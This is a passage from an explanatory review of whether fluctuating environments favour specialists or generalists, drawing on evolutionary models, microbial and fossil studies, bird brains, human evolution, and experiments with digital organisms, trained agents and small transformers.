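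A specialist that arises at the start of its favoured state multiplies quickly. More individuals produce more mutations, so the wait for the next mutation, T, is short. Because the lineage is fitter, its next wait is shorter too, and its lead grows with each further mutation. When the environment changes, the specialist does badly for an equal time, but the early advantage outweighs this setback, which comes later and has fewer remaining steps in which to compound.

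A specialist that arises at the start of its unfavourable state has the opposite experience. These cases do not cancel out, because small differences in a lineage's fitness have a very large effect on its chance of taking over. In the example with a Δs of 0.1 and 100 generations in each state, McEnany and Good's approximation makes a specialist mutation about 150 times as likely to succeed as a generalist one if it arises at the best moment, and about 1/150 as likely at the worst. Averaged over all moments, the advantage is about 15-fold. For specialist mutations that are rare in a regular environment, the general formula is

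ln(specialist's chance / generalist's chance) ≈ Δs × τ/2 − ln(Δs × τ).

### When this advantage appears

If the environment changes quickly, a specialist mutation has no time to produce extra descendants before conditions reverse, and the outcome again depends on the geometric mean. McEnany and Good treat the advantage as negligible when Δs × τ is below about 2.25, which for a Δs of 0.1 means fewer than about 22 generations in each state. The yeast in Fasanello and colleagues' experiment had only about ten generations per state, probably too few for this mechanism to matter unless mutations had very large effects.

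If the environment changes very slowly, a mutation can take over within a single state. Whether it spreads then depends on its effect in that state, and any harm it causes in the other state matters little until the environment changes. The specialist advantage in a fluctuating environment occurs at intermediate rates of change, where each state lasts long enough to change a mutation's frequency substantially but the mutation needs several cycles to take over.

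Melbinger and Vergassola (2015), in *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions*, show that the result differs without new mutations. They modelled competition between two types, only one of which had a randomly fluctuating growth rate. To have an even chance of winning from equal numbers, the variable type must grow faster on average by Δ²/2, where Δ is the strength of its fluctuations. This penalty does not shrink in larger populations. The fluctuations in their model are rapid, so the result agrees with McEnany and Good's fast case and with older theory.

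Irregular change strengthens specialists' advantage in McEnany and Good's model. For instance, a specialist lineage might get an unusually long favourable period soon after it arises. When specialist mutations were rare, even modest irregularity raised their chance of success another tenfold, and in extreme cases they were 10 billion times as likely to succeed as generalist mutations. When specialist mutations were common, the advantage was much smaller because many lineages benefited from the same long period and competed with each other.

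When specialist mutations were common, the successful lineages also seemed to anticipate the next environment. The most useful specialist mutations suited the current environmental state during its first half and the next state during its second half. The mutations still arose at random, and the lineages that happened to acquire them at the right time survived.

In the model, selection for specialist mutations need not produce a permanently specialised population, because a successful lineage accumulates mutations suited to both states, and their trade-offs can partly cancel out. If specialist mutations are as good on average as generalist ones, selection for them can speed up adaptation slightly, or by as much as a factor of two when the environment changes irregularly. If they are worse on average, adaptation can slow down because they displace mutations that would have raised long-term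 fitness more.

The model has only two environments and no recombination, so beneficial mutations in different individuals cannot combine in one genome. It also leaves out epistasis and assumes that the supply of each kind of mutation never runs low. These assumptions suit large microbial populations over limited periods much better than animals or sexually reproducing plants. McEnany and Good propose testing the prediction by tracking barcoded lineages as the environment switches more slowly. Mutations with strong trade-offs should then succeed more often, especially those that arise near the start of a favourable period.

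### Generalists that are hard to reach

A population can also fail to become generalist because few mutational routes lead to generalism. This is a practical problem in vaccine research. Some antibodies recognise many strains of HIV, but the immune system rarely produces them. The B cells that make antibodies mutate and compete within the body, and usually evolve to recognise one strain well.

Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues (2019), in *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists*, modelled two versions of the problem. In the first, generalists are as fit as specialists but much rarer among the possible genotypes. Two antigens, the molecules that antibodies bind to, share 12 sites and differ at 7. An antibody survives only if it binds strongly enough to the antigen present at the time.

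Sachdeva and colleagues started about 500 identical specialists on one antigen, then switched back and forth between it and a second antigen. Under fast switching, the population usually died out before a generalist appeared. Under slow switching, generalists appeared but then mutated back into specialists, because for long periods nothing selected against losing the ability to bind the absent antigen. At an intermediate speed, generalists had time to evolve but not to specialise again.

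The first stage needs slow change and the second needs fast change, so Sachdeva and colleagues also tried a "chirp", in which each period lasts five sixths as long as the one before. If one period lasted 60 days, the next would last 50 and the one after that about 42. The chirp produced generalists more reliably than any fixed speed.

In the second version, low-fitness genotypes separate generalists from specialists. Fast switching leaves the population where it started, because selection responds to average fitness across the two environments and every small step away lowers it. With slower switching, the population moves towards a different specialist each time. Its route varies with the order of mutations, and it sometimes reaches a generalist. It then stays there through further switches, because the generalist is fit in both environments. Very slow switching adds waiting time and eventually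 allows the population to leave generalist genotypes too.

When Sachdeva and colleagues based the model on antibody sequences from a patient with HIV, switching between antigens produced generalists, but presenting both at once did not. Switching worked less well when they reassigned the antibodies so that specialists on the two antigens were more alike. The population then tended to move back and forth between similar specialists without exploring much.

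Wang and Dai (2019) varied how closely two environments were related in *Evolving generalists via dynamic sculpting of rugged landscapes*. Their genotypes have 12 sites, and each site's contribution to fitness in the second environment is either the same as in the first or exactly reversed. Each contribution also depends on other sites, which creates many local peaks (genotypes that no single mutation can improve). A generalist is a genotype at a peak in both environments.

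In a constant environment, a population climbs the nearest fitness peak and stays there. After the environment switches, the same genotype may be on a slope that leads to another peak, and a few switches can take the population to a generalist peak, shared by both environments, that it could not have reached in either one alone. Fit generalists were most likely to evolve when the environments were moderately related and the landscape was moderately rugged. Environments that are too different share few or no peaks, and when they are too similar, a specialist peak in one is rarely on a slope leading to a generalist peak in the other.

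Sachdeva and colleagues instead found that specialists should be as unrelated as possible, but they had guaranteed a shared generalist peak in advance. In Wang and Dai's model, making the environments less related also removes shared peaks. That model is probably the better guide when nobody knows whether a good generalist exists.

These models support Fasanello and colleagues' suggestion that alternating conditions can lead yeast to broad solutions that they do not reach under constant conditions. They do not contradict McEnany and Good, whose model has no epistasis and therefore no valleys to cross. "Intermediate" also refers to different speeds of environmental change in these studies. Wang and Dai's populations reach a peak before each switch, while the specialist advantage in McEnany and Good's model depends on the environment changing several times before a mutation takes over.

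### Growth in plenty and death in famine

Even if the trade-off between resources never changes, a second trade-off can also affect whether conditions favour a specialist or a generalist. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* (Niimi, Furusawa and Himeoka, 2026) models microbes that are fed in occasional pulses, each containing one of two nutrients. The microbes multiply until the nutrient runs out, then gradually die off until the next pulse.

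The generalist grows at rate m on both nutrients. One specialist grows at 2m on the first and m/2 on the second, and the other does the reverse. This strong trade-off remains the same throughout. Cells that grow faster also die faster during the next famine, at a rate of 0.01 × e^(growth rate). Niimi and colleagues based this relationship on experiments in which *E. coli* that had grown faster died faster when starved.

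The type with the highest ratio of average growth rate to average death rate wins. The model's formulas give these values:

| Type | Average growth rate | Average death rate | Growth / death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, m = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.0149 | 26.8 |
| Specialists, m = 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.0172 | 29.0 |
| Generalist, m = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.0223 | 35.9 |
| Specialists, m = 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.0322 | 31.0 |

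When m is 0.4, the specialists win. Doubling every growth rate makes the generalist win, because death rises faster than growth and the specialists' fastest growth is now followed by very heavy losses.

The ratio matters because a stable population has to gain as much during a feast as it loses during a famine. When famines last 29 times as long as feasts, a type with a ratio of 29 can hold its numbers steady, while a type with a ratio of 26.8 declines. As the type with the higher ratio becomes common, it eats each pulse of food faster, which shortens the feasts until the other type can no longer recover between famines.

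Both specialists have to be present to beat the generalist. A lone specialist consumes its poorer nutrient slowly, which gives the generalist a long time to grow before that nutrient runs out. The second specialist uses it up quickly. One specialist's success can therefore depend on another that it competes with.

Longer famines can raise the specialists' average numbers even where the generalist has the higher ratio. After a long famine every type is rare, so the generalist has little head start when the next pulse arrives, and the specialist on that nutrient grows fastest. With m at 0.8 and pulses more than about 400 time units apart, the specialists' average numbers exceeded the generalist's. Irregular pulses also helped the specialists. Niimi and colleagues attribute these high averages to short bursts of growth and do not take them as evidence that specialists are fitter.

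When Niimi and colleagues allowed 51 strategies instead of three, the change from generalists to specialists became gradual. With three nutrients, the specialists that evolved were good at using two of them, and with four nutrients they were good at using three. Niimi and colleagues found no conditions in which specialists on a single nutrient could coexist stably.

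## Do generalist species fare better over long periods of change?

The models and experiments described so far mostly concern selection within populations. Over millions of years, the mix of species also changes as some die out and others split into new ones. Suppose a region has 50 generalist and 50 specialist species, and every million years 10 per cent of the generalists and 20 per cent of the specialists go extinct. After five million years, about 30 generalists and 16 specialists are left. Generalists have gone from half of the species to nearly two thirds, although no species has become more generalist.

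The two processes can also work against each other. In two extinct subfamilies of North American dogs, lineages evolved towards large bodies and diets of more than 70 per cent meat before they disappeared. *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations* (Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh, 2018) describes this as a possible ratchet. Dogs that became specialised meat-eaters lost the teeth that grind plants, and lost teeth rarely evolve again. Selection within each species may therefore have favoured specialised hunters while making the species more likely to die out.

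### Specialists are declining now

Comparisons between species usually define a specialist as a species that uses fewer habitats or foods than others. Habitat and food use are easier to observe than fitness in each environment, but they can be misleading. A species may use many foods because each individual eats many of them, or because different individuals specialise on different ones.

*Worldwide decline of specialist species*, a 2011 review, reports that generalists are replacing specialists in many places, as niche theory predicts. In *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?*, Colles, Liow and Prinzing (2009) compared this kind of evidence with evidence from fossils and the family trees of living species. They also repeated the comparison using only the few studies free of the biases they had identified.

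| Evidence | Studies in which specialists did worse | Same, without the biased studies |
|---|---|---|
| Recent population trends | Most | 73% |
| Fossils | 10 of 16 on how long species or larger groups lasted; 4 of 6 on survival of extinction events | 45% |
| Family trees | About 20% | 43% |

These are counts of studies, so they do not show how much greater the specialists' risk is. The recent evidence is strongest for species that specialise on a habitat, and for insects and plants that depend on each other, where specialists did worse in 13 of 15 cases. The evidence on diet in other animals is weaker. Colles and colleagues suggest that a predator or plant-eater may depend on certain features of its food rather than on a particular species, so when one food species disappears it can switch to another with the same features.

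A community can also become less specialised without losing any specialists. If it has ten specialist and ten generalist birds and the generalists double, the specialists' share falls from a half to a third. Sullivan, Newson and Pearce-Higgins found that UK bird communities had become less specialised partly because the most generalist species had increased strongly.

### Narrow niches, small ranges and small numbers

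Rare species tend to look specialised even when they are not. A bird that uses four habitats equally has a one-in-four chance of appearing to use only one if observers see it twice, and almost no chance if they see it 20 times. Many studies of recent declines do not correct for this bias, and Colles and colleagues consider that one of the studies' more worrying weaknesses.

Abundance can also change how many habitats a species really uses. *When species become generalists* reports that 34 bird species, 36 per cent of those studied, used a broader range of habitats in years when they were more abundant, while only one used a narrower range. A species may therefore become a "specialist" because it is declining and withdrawing into its best habitat.

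Specialists also tend to have smaller geographic ranges, and a small range puts a species at risk whatever its diet or habitat. Among tropical butterflies, species with limited ranges have three times the extinction risk of widespread ones. Niche breadth and range size can each affect the other, since a broad niche lets a species live in more places, and a species that spreads widely meets more habitats. Colles and colleagues cite a fossil study in which the apparent benefit of a broad niche disappeared after the analysis accounted for range size.

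### How long species last

Fossils record extinctions directly, whereas family trees of living species only allow researchers to infer them. In a 2015 study, Smits estimated how long about 2,000 species of North American mammals lasted over roughly the past 65 million years. The model accounted for body size, geographic range, ancestry and when each species arose. Its estimates correspond to these approximate differences in duration:

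| Comparison | Difference in duration | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Omnivores and carnivores | Omnivores 10% longer | 7% shorter to 29% longer |
| Herbivores and carnivores | Herbivores 7% shorter | 19% shorter to 7% longer |
| Ground-dwellers and tree-dwellers | Ground-dwellers 24% longer | 7% to 44% longer |
| Wide and narrow ranges (two standard deviations apart) | Wide-ranging species 51% longer | 34% to 71% longer |

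Smits concludes that generalists outlast specialists. The results point in that direction, but the difference between omnivores and carnivores is small and uncertain, and range size matters much more. The omnivore category also includes fruit-eaters, whose diets need not be broad. Omnivores may also have less distinctive features than other mammals, and Smits acknowledges that several successive forms could therefore be mistaken for one long-lived species.

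The difference between ground-dwellers and tree-dwellers is clearer, but it may reflect a single historical change, as forests gave way to more open landscapes during this period. Smits could not tell whether tree-dwelling mammals are always at greater risk or were only more affected by that change. In a separate analysis of brachiopods (shelled marine animals), Smits found that environmental generalists outlasted specialists in every group of genera that arose at the same time.

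Balisi and colleagues studied 107 extinct species of dog and found that the longest-lasting ones ate moderate amounts of meat, while short-lived species had all kinds of diet. They found no linear relationship between how much meat a species ate and how long it lasted. *Cormocyon copei* lasted the longest, at about 13 million years, while the three species best adapted to eating plants lasted between 1.6 and 2.7 million years.

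Among the more carnivorous dogs, how long a species lasted fell significantly as meat-eating increased (p = 0.044), but only after Balisi and colleagues excluded three specialised species that lasted between 6 and 9 million years. Among the less carnivorous dogs, the decline was not significant. Part of the overall pattern could be due to chance, because if most species have moderate diets, the longest-lived species will probably have one too.

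Missing fossils could distort these comparisons in either direction. A specialist from a habitat that rarely preserves fossils may seem shorter-lived than it was, or may leave no fossils. Balisi and colleagues had to exclude 23 species known from a single site, which may have included some of the most specialised and short-lived.

Traits other than niche breadth also affect survival. *Differences in extinction selectivity and their relationship to functional traits*, a 2026 study of molluscs, found that each extra milliwatt of basal metabolic rate lowered a species' odds of survival by about 11 per cent. If species with broad niches also tend to use less energy, a comparison that doesn't account for metabolism will overstate the benefit of breadth.

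### Is specialisation a dead end?

Even if specialist species die out sooner, specialist lineages can persist by producing new species faster. In the example at the start of this section, specialists would remain half of all species if new specialist species appeared often enough to make up for their higher extinction rate. Specialists might form new species faster because a species that depends on scattered patches of habitat easily breaks up into isolated populations, which may evolve into separate species.

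If specialisation is an evolutionary dead end, specialists should mostly be recent, isolated lineages with few descendants, and they should rarely give rise to generalists. Colles and colleagues describe bark beetles that fit this pattern. The species that feed on a single genus of tree appear only near the tips of the beetles' family tree. But butterflies of the tribe Nymphalini began as specialists and later produced generalists. The plant *Dalechampia* also became more generalist after it reached Madagascar, which lacked the specialised pollinators it had relied on in Africa.

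Colles and colleagues suggest that these differences depend on why a species is specialised. An animal whose mouthparts can handle only one food has no alternative when that food disappears. Another may be able to eat many foods but choose only the best one because it has enough time to search for it, and it can become less choosy when conditions change.

*Is specialization an evolutionary dead end?* (2016) applied the same tests to ten family trees in which specialisation had evolved several times. It compared how recently specialists and generalists had split from their relatives, how many species descended from each origin of specialisation, and whether specialists were clustered or scattered across the tree. Specialisation looked like a dead end in two of the ten, a group of plants with specific pollinators and a group of flies with specific hosts. Most of the others could not be distinguished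 from trees in which specialisation had no effect. The tests could have missed moderate effects, because a family tree of living species omits every lineage that died out.

Larger studies disagree about the direction of any effect:

- Among 3,224 species of perching birds, *Linking Ecological Specialization to Its Macroevolutionary Consequences* found no difference in diversification between those that nest in holes and those that do not.
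- Among 1,255 microbes, *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution* estimated that generalists form new species 19 times as fast as specialists.
- *Ecological and evolutionary processes involved in shaping microbial habitat generalists and specialists* used the same kind of model on microbes from city parks and found the reverse. Specialist bacteria and archaea formed new species nearly twice as fast as generalists and went extinct far less often.

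The microbe results may conflict because the researchers sampled different organisms or defined "generalist" differently. A species can also be a specialist in one respect and a generalist in another, as *Evolutionary ecology of specialization* points out. For example, a bird that nests only in holes may eat almost anything.

Rolland and Salamin (2016), in *Niche width impacts vertebrate diversification*, found that climate specialists had diversified faster than generalists among 2,340 amphibian, 4,563 mammal and 9,823 bird species. Yet specialists tend to be more threatened today. Rolland and Salamin suggest that current extinctions differ from those over the groups' whole history, which could explain why specialists fare worse in studies of recent declines but better in studies of evolutionary trees.

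They measured specialisation by a species' climatic breadth, the difference between the warmest and coldest average temperatures within its range. When a species splits in two, each new species may inherit only part of the old range and so look more specialised. Another possibility, then, is that frequent splitting produces apparent specialists, even if specialisation does not speed up the formation of species.

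### Variable climates and broad tolerances

Daniel Janzen's 1967 work is a standard reference for the prediction that species in variable climates have broader tolerances than those in stable ones. Consistent with this, cold-blooded animals at higher latitudes have broader tolerances, as described earlier. But this pattern does not show whether seasonal climates selected for broader tolerance within each species or whether narrowly tolerant species failed to survive there.

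Maps of where species live are a poor substitute for measured tolerances, because competitors, barriers and history also limit ranges. Whether a species counts as a specialist or a generalist also depends on which temperatures are used. When Rolland and Salamin used the hottest and coldest months instead of annual averages, 12 per cent of birds, 16 per cent of mammals and 24 per cent of amphibians were reclassified from one to the other.

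A species that tolerates a wide range of climates may still use fewer habitats where the climate is harsh. *Changes in habitat specificity of species at their climatic range boundaries* (2009) found that 71 per cent of 41 British butterfly species used a broader range of habitats where winters were milder. A typical species with 26 per cent of its individuals in its favoured habitat at its warmest site would have about 70 per cent in that habitat at its coldest site. Presumably, fewer habitats are suitable near the limit of the climate a species can tolerate.

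### Two kinds of bird in the same winters

Large brains may help animals cope with change by letting them find new foods or adjust their behaviour. This idea, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, predicts that birds in variable climates should have large brains for their body size. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* supports it, although environmental variation explains little about brain size in some groups.

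Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, examined the whole distribution of bird brain sizes, not just the average. They divided the world into six climatic regions and compared the 1,280 non-migratory species in their sample with 10,000 random draws for each region. Where temperatures were lowest, most variable and least predictable, very large and very small brains were both more common than expected, and intermediate ones were almost absent.

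The small-brained birds cope differently. Grouse, for example, can live on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are plentiful even in snow but need a large gut to digest. Small-brained birds in these regions also tend to have large bodies, which retain heat and store fat, and to produce many young, which helps their populations recover after heavy losses. Large-brained birds have richer diets and fewer young.

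Large guts and large brains both use a lot of energy, so a bird with a moderate-sized gut and brain may do worse than one with a large gut or a large brain, as under Levins' strong trade-off. The 623 migratory species in the study did not show the same split, which suggests that the need to survive the winter produces it. A grouse also avoids much of the variation that a flexible bird faces, because its food hardly changes with the seasons. A variable climate can thus favour a species that specialises in something that stays constant.

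Close relatives inherit similar brains, so several species of grouse don't count as independent cases of small brains evolving in harsh climates. Large-brained birds may also have evolved elsewhere and moved into variable regions later. Other pressures may matter more across birds as a whole. Hardie and Cooney (2022) studied 1,886 species in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* and found that how chicks develop and how adults forage have strong effects on brain size.

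### Changing climates and human ancestors

The palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts proposed that our ancestors evolved flexible thinking and behaviour because their habitats kept changing. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* contrasts this variability selection hypothesis with explanations based on one type of habitat, such as the savannah hypothesis that our ancestors adapted to open grassland.

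Climatic change could have produced larger brains through either process described at the start of this section. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* distinguishes hypotheses about selection on individuals over a few generations from hypotheses about whole lineages, which die out over thousands of years if they cannot cope with the worst periods. Testing the two kinds of hypothesis requires different climate records.

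The survival of already large-brained species seems to explain only a minor part of the trend towards larger brains. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an analysis by Du and colleagues in which 64 to 88 per cent of the trend arose within lineages, depending on how many species the researchers recognised. Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge had argued that the trend came from the success of some species over others, with little change inside each species.

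That result does not show that a variable climate caused the growth within lineages. A 20,000-year climate cycle, for example, lasts about 800 human generations. In Botero and colleagues' model, cycles this slow favour developmental plasticity or adaptive tracking, neither of which requires animals to keep adjusting their behaviour throughout life. Variability selection is more plausible if conditions also changed sharply within lifetimes, or if the traits that helped in one period still helped in the next.

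Brain volume roughly doubled between early *Homo* and late *Homo sapiens*, with periods of growth and stability over about two million years. Ben-Dor and Barkai argue that a problem of fixed size cannot explain such prolonged change, because a lineage should stop changing once it has solved the problem. If they are right, variability selection has to explain why the demands on our ancestors kept increasing, for instance because the climate became steadily more variable. Ben-Dor and Barkai instead favour declining prey size as the explanation, with our ancestors' own activities continually making their problem harder. A fixed problem might still produce a long trend if something else, such as a shortage of rich food, limited brain growth for much of that time.

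Human ancestors are also a single case, so other primates could provide a more general test. According to *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity*, one study found that primates in more variable climates invent new behaviours more often, but a repeat with more species did not find the link.

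## What have artificial agents done in changing environments?

An artificial agent is a program that receives observations and selects actions according to a rule called its policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and a training algorithm calculates how to adjust the numbers in the agent's neural network (its weights) to make high rewards more likely. Simulated evolution copies many programs or networks with random mutations instead of calculated adjustments, and those that perform best leave the most copies.

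Simulated evolution is the closer of the two to the microbe experiments described above. Simulated populations have tracked changing conditions or evolved plasticity or broad tolerance, depending largely on which of these responses the researchers made possible.

### Digital organisms

Avida is a software world of self-replicating programs that compete for space. Each program has a genome, a list of simple instructions, which it copies with occasional errors. Programs that perform certain logical operations, called tasks, run faster and so reproduce sooner.

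In *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) rewarded programs constantly for one task and switched the reward for a second task on and off, in cycles of about 30 generations. During the "on" phase, performing the second task made a program run 32 times faster. During the "off" phase, it had no effect in a benign treatment and made the program run 32 times slower in a harsh one. In a control treatment, both rewards stayed on. Each treatment had 50 populations, which evolved for about 6,000 generations.

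In the changing worlds, populations repeatedly lost and regained the second task. When one mutation disabled the task, another mutation elsewhere restored it more often than in the control populations. The genomes also contained many disabled remnants of code that had once performed the task, but these explained only a small part of the difference in how easily populations regained it.

Canino-Koning and colleagues then added 75 new tasks, each worth a 20 per cent increase in speed. Populations still in the harsh cycle performed far fewer tasks than the control, while those still in the benign cycle did about as well as the control. When the researchers stopped the harsh cycle as they added the tasks, the discovery of new tasks recovered to the control's level. The continuing swings therefore hindered discovery more than the history of change did, probably because a 20 per cent bonus is small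 compared with a 32-fold penalty.

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) varied the speed and predictability of change. Some populations alternated between two environments about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, and each environment penalised tasks that the other rewarded. Others moved at random among 64 environments about every 30 generations. After 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common genome in each population, created every variant with one or two mutations (more than three million per genome) and counted those perfectly suited to the opposite environment.

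| Regime | Median number of variants suited to the opposite environment |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Regular, every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Regular, every 30 generations | About 45,800 |
| Random, every 30 generations | 16 |

Populations whose environment had alternated every 30 generations could thus readapt quickly to a familiar environment, but they had no advantage when Kumawat and colleagues rewarded 127 unfamiliar tasks. In a second set of experiments, the mutation rate could also evolve, and it stayed much higher when the environment changed every 30 generations than when it was constant. Descendants of these 30-generation populations then evolved about 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor and 18 for descendants of the populations whose environment had changed fastest. Transplanting the evolved mutation rates into genomes from the first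 set of experiments reproduced these differences. Readapting to old conditions and adapting to new ones therefore depended on different properties of the population.

None of this shows whether change favours generalists. Kumawat and colleagues deliberately chose penalties that prevented any type from doing well in both environments, and their programs could not sense which environment they were in.

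Lalejini and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity Stabilizes Evolution in Fluctuating Environments*, evolved two groups of populations in the same changing world. Three tasks earned rewards and three others earned penalties, and the two sets swapped every 15 to 20 generations. Only one group had instructions for detecting whether a task currently earned a reward. The researchers continued with the populations in this group that had evolved perfect plasticity, meaning they performed exactly the rewarded tasks in each environment.

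From then on, the plastic populations changed genetically almost as slowly as populations in a constant world. When the researchers added 71 new tasks, non-plastic lineages discovered more of them than plastic lineages did but performed fewer at the end. In 97 per cent of cases where a non-plastic lineage lost a new task, its original tasks changed at the same moment. Mutations that switched off a penalised task apparently broke useful ones as well. Plasticity therefore helped the populations accumulate a broad set of abilities, although the perfectly reliable sensors made this a favourable case.

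### Breadth and network size

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022), in *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, let tolerance breadth evolve. Each individual had its own mutation rate and a tolerance curve like those in Lynch and Gabriel's model. They call the curve's breadth "plasticity", but it works like a broad fixed phenotype because individuals do not respond to cues. The individuals lived in up to 100 niches with slightly different conditions, under a climate that was constant, cyclical or noisy.

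In a constant climate with one niche, breadth almost disappeared. With many poor niches, breadth persisted as long as individuals competed only within their own niche, because a broad individual could reproduce in several niches. This supports the earlier conclusion, from models of local competition, that breadth does not prove the environment fluctuated in the past.

In Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's simulations of a cyclical climate, populations survived small swings at any speed but medium ones only when the cycle was slow. Fast, large swings wiped them out. The survivors increased both the breadth of their tolerance curves and their mutation rates at each transition. No population relied on breadth alone in fast cycles or on mutation alone in slow ones, although an earlier simulation had suggested this would happen. In a noisy climate, every population with only one niche died out. These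 results depend on the assumption that a broader tolerance curve must have a lower peak.

*Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026) used simulated evolution to test whether variable environments select for large brains. The agents searched a grid for food and could learn during their lives which colours were edible and which were poisonous. Larger neural networks used more energy. In changing worlds, these colours changed with four seasons, either repeating the same pattern or taking new values each time. Some populations lived with four seasons throughout, while others first spent 100 generations or more with one unchanging season.

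Networks shrank in the changing worlds. Populations that began in a static world still had larger networks at the end of the 1,100 generations, and they found more food when the changes were unpredictable. When the changes were predictable, starting in a static world made no significant difference to how much food they found. Heesom-Green and colleagues think this supports the view that large brains evolve in stable conditions and later help animals colonise variable ones.

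The support is limited, because networks hardly grew in the static world either. The correlation between network size and generation there was only 0.037, so the static period seems mainly to have delayed the shrinkage. It may also have had other benefits, such as giving agents time to evolve better rules for learning.

### When a trained agent learns not to learn

Training by reward can give an agent either a fixed behaviour or the ability to learn during its lifetime. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out when each is better, then checked whether training produces the better one. In their simplest test, an agent's life consists of T pulls, each on one of two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0. The uncertain lever's average reward stays the same throughout a life but differs between lives, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σₚ. Individual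 rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of σₗ.

A large σₚ means that lives differ greatly, so there is more to gain from finding out about the uncertain lever. A large σₗ makes learning slow, because each pull reveals little. If the agent tries the uncertain lever n times and then commits to whichever lever looks better, its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) × G(n).

The first term is the average loss from n trials. G(n) is the expected reward per pull afterwards, counting zero for lives in which the agent settles on the safe lever. It rises as the agent makes more trials, but each trial also leaves fewer pulls on which to use the information. The formula gives these results:

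| Spread between lives (σₚ) | Noise (σₗ) | Lifetime (T) | Best number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

When σₚ and σₗ are both 1, learning becomes worthwhile at a lifetime of 41 pulls. If the noise rises to 5, learning becomes worthwhile only at about 1,020 pulls. In both cases the uncertain lever is better in 16 per cent of lives, so a fixed preference for the safe lever can be best even when the better lever varies a good deal between lives. In the last row, the uncertain lever is better in only about one life in 2,300, so there is almost nothing to gain from trying it.

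Lange and Sprekeler then trained networks with a memory on this problem. A network's weights stayed fixed during a lifetime, but its memory could carry information from one pull to the next. The networks' behaviour closely matched the theory. Some explored and then used what they had found, while others always pulled the safe lever, and the boundary between the two behaviours moved with the length of the lifetime as predicted.

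Near the boundary, the outcome also depended on chance. The researchers trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights under conditions where learning was slightly better. Some learned to explore, but others never tried the uncertain lever. Well away from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. As in Levins' graph with a strong trade-off, the starting point could determine which of two very different solutions training reached.

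A maze experiment gave a similar result, with three strategies. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places, and a large one in any of eleven. After each reward the agent returned to the start, so it could use the same route again. Agents trained with short lifetimes always went to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Agents also did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one they had in training, so an agent's flexibility may suit only the timescale it trained on.

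In both tests, conditions stayed constant within each life. Lange and Sprekeler suspected that in a changing world, how long conditions stay similar would matter in much the same way as the length of a life, but they did not test this.

### Randomised environments and memory

Researchers often train an agent on many randomly varied versions of an environment so that it can handle versions it has not seen. What the agent learns depends partly on whether its policy has memory.

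Suppose a robot has to push boxes that look identical. Half the boxes need a force of 2 units and half need 6, and the penalty for each push is the square of the error in force. Without memory, the best policy is to use a force of 4 every time, which gives a total penalty of 40 over ten pushes of the same box. A policy with memory can use a force of 4 on the first push, then use the box's movement to work out the right force for the other nine, for a total penalty of 4. The first policy is a compromise, like a fixed generalist phenotype, while the second resembles reversible plasticity.

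Training without memory can produce a specialist instead of a compromise. If the robot scores a point only when its force is within 1 unit of the right one, a compromise force of 4 never scores. The best memoryless policy is then to specialise in one type of box and fail with the other. Randomising the environment therefore produces a fixed generalist only if the trade-off is weak.

Memory is also less useful when it goes out of date. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) compared simulated agents navigating a changing world. An agent that remembered and planned could do much better than one that followed the strongest smell, as long as the changes and uncertainties were not too large.

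More recent work has looked for the same pattern in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer can store an answer in its weights during training. It can also work out an answer from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, much as plasticity leaves the genotype unchanged.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on two tasks. In the first, the network predicted a point on a wave from ten other points. In the second, it labelled a handwritten character as 0 or 1 after seeing two labelled examples, one of which showed the same character. The researchers varied how long the right answers stayed the same during training and how accurate the examples in the prompt were. They then tested each network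 with prompts that contradicted the current training answers and measured whether its output matched the prompt or those answers.

The results largely matched the biological theory. Networks relied on the prompt when the answers changed often and the examples were reliable, and on their weights when the answers were stable. In the character task, the reliability of the examples mattered most until each label had less than about a 2.5 per cent chance of changing at each training step.

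The one clear exception was that networks kept using the labels in the prompt when those labels were always correct, even if the right answers never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer can easily maintain the ability to use the prompt, or that learning to store the answers instead is too hard. Copying a label from the prompt is simple, whereas storing the answers means memorising labels for 1,623 characters.

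An experiment on the effect of difficulty reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with stable answers and mostly reliable examples. Networks relied on their weights first and switched to the prompt later, whereas with 1,623 characters they had used the prompt from early on. How easily a network can learn each strategy therefore affects which one it uses first, even if the environment eventually favours the other.

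Ku and colleagues measured which information the networks used, not how many settings they could handle. To measure breadth as the yeast and mite experiments did, researchers would have to compare agents from changing environments with specialists trained in each setting. Few experiments do this, even among those that vary the pattern of change. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), for example, varied how much the demands on simulated walking robots conflicted and whether the robots could sense a change coming. But it compared robots that inherited what their parents had learned with those that did not.

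### Training on one task after another

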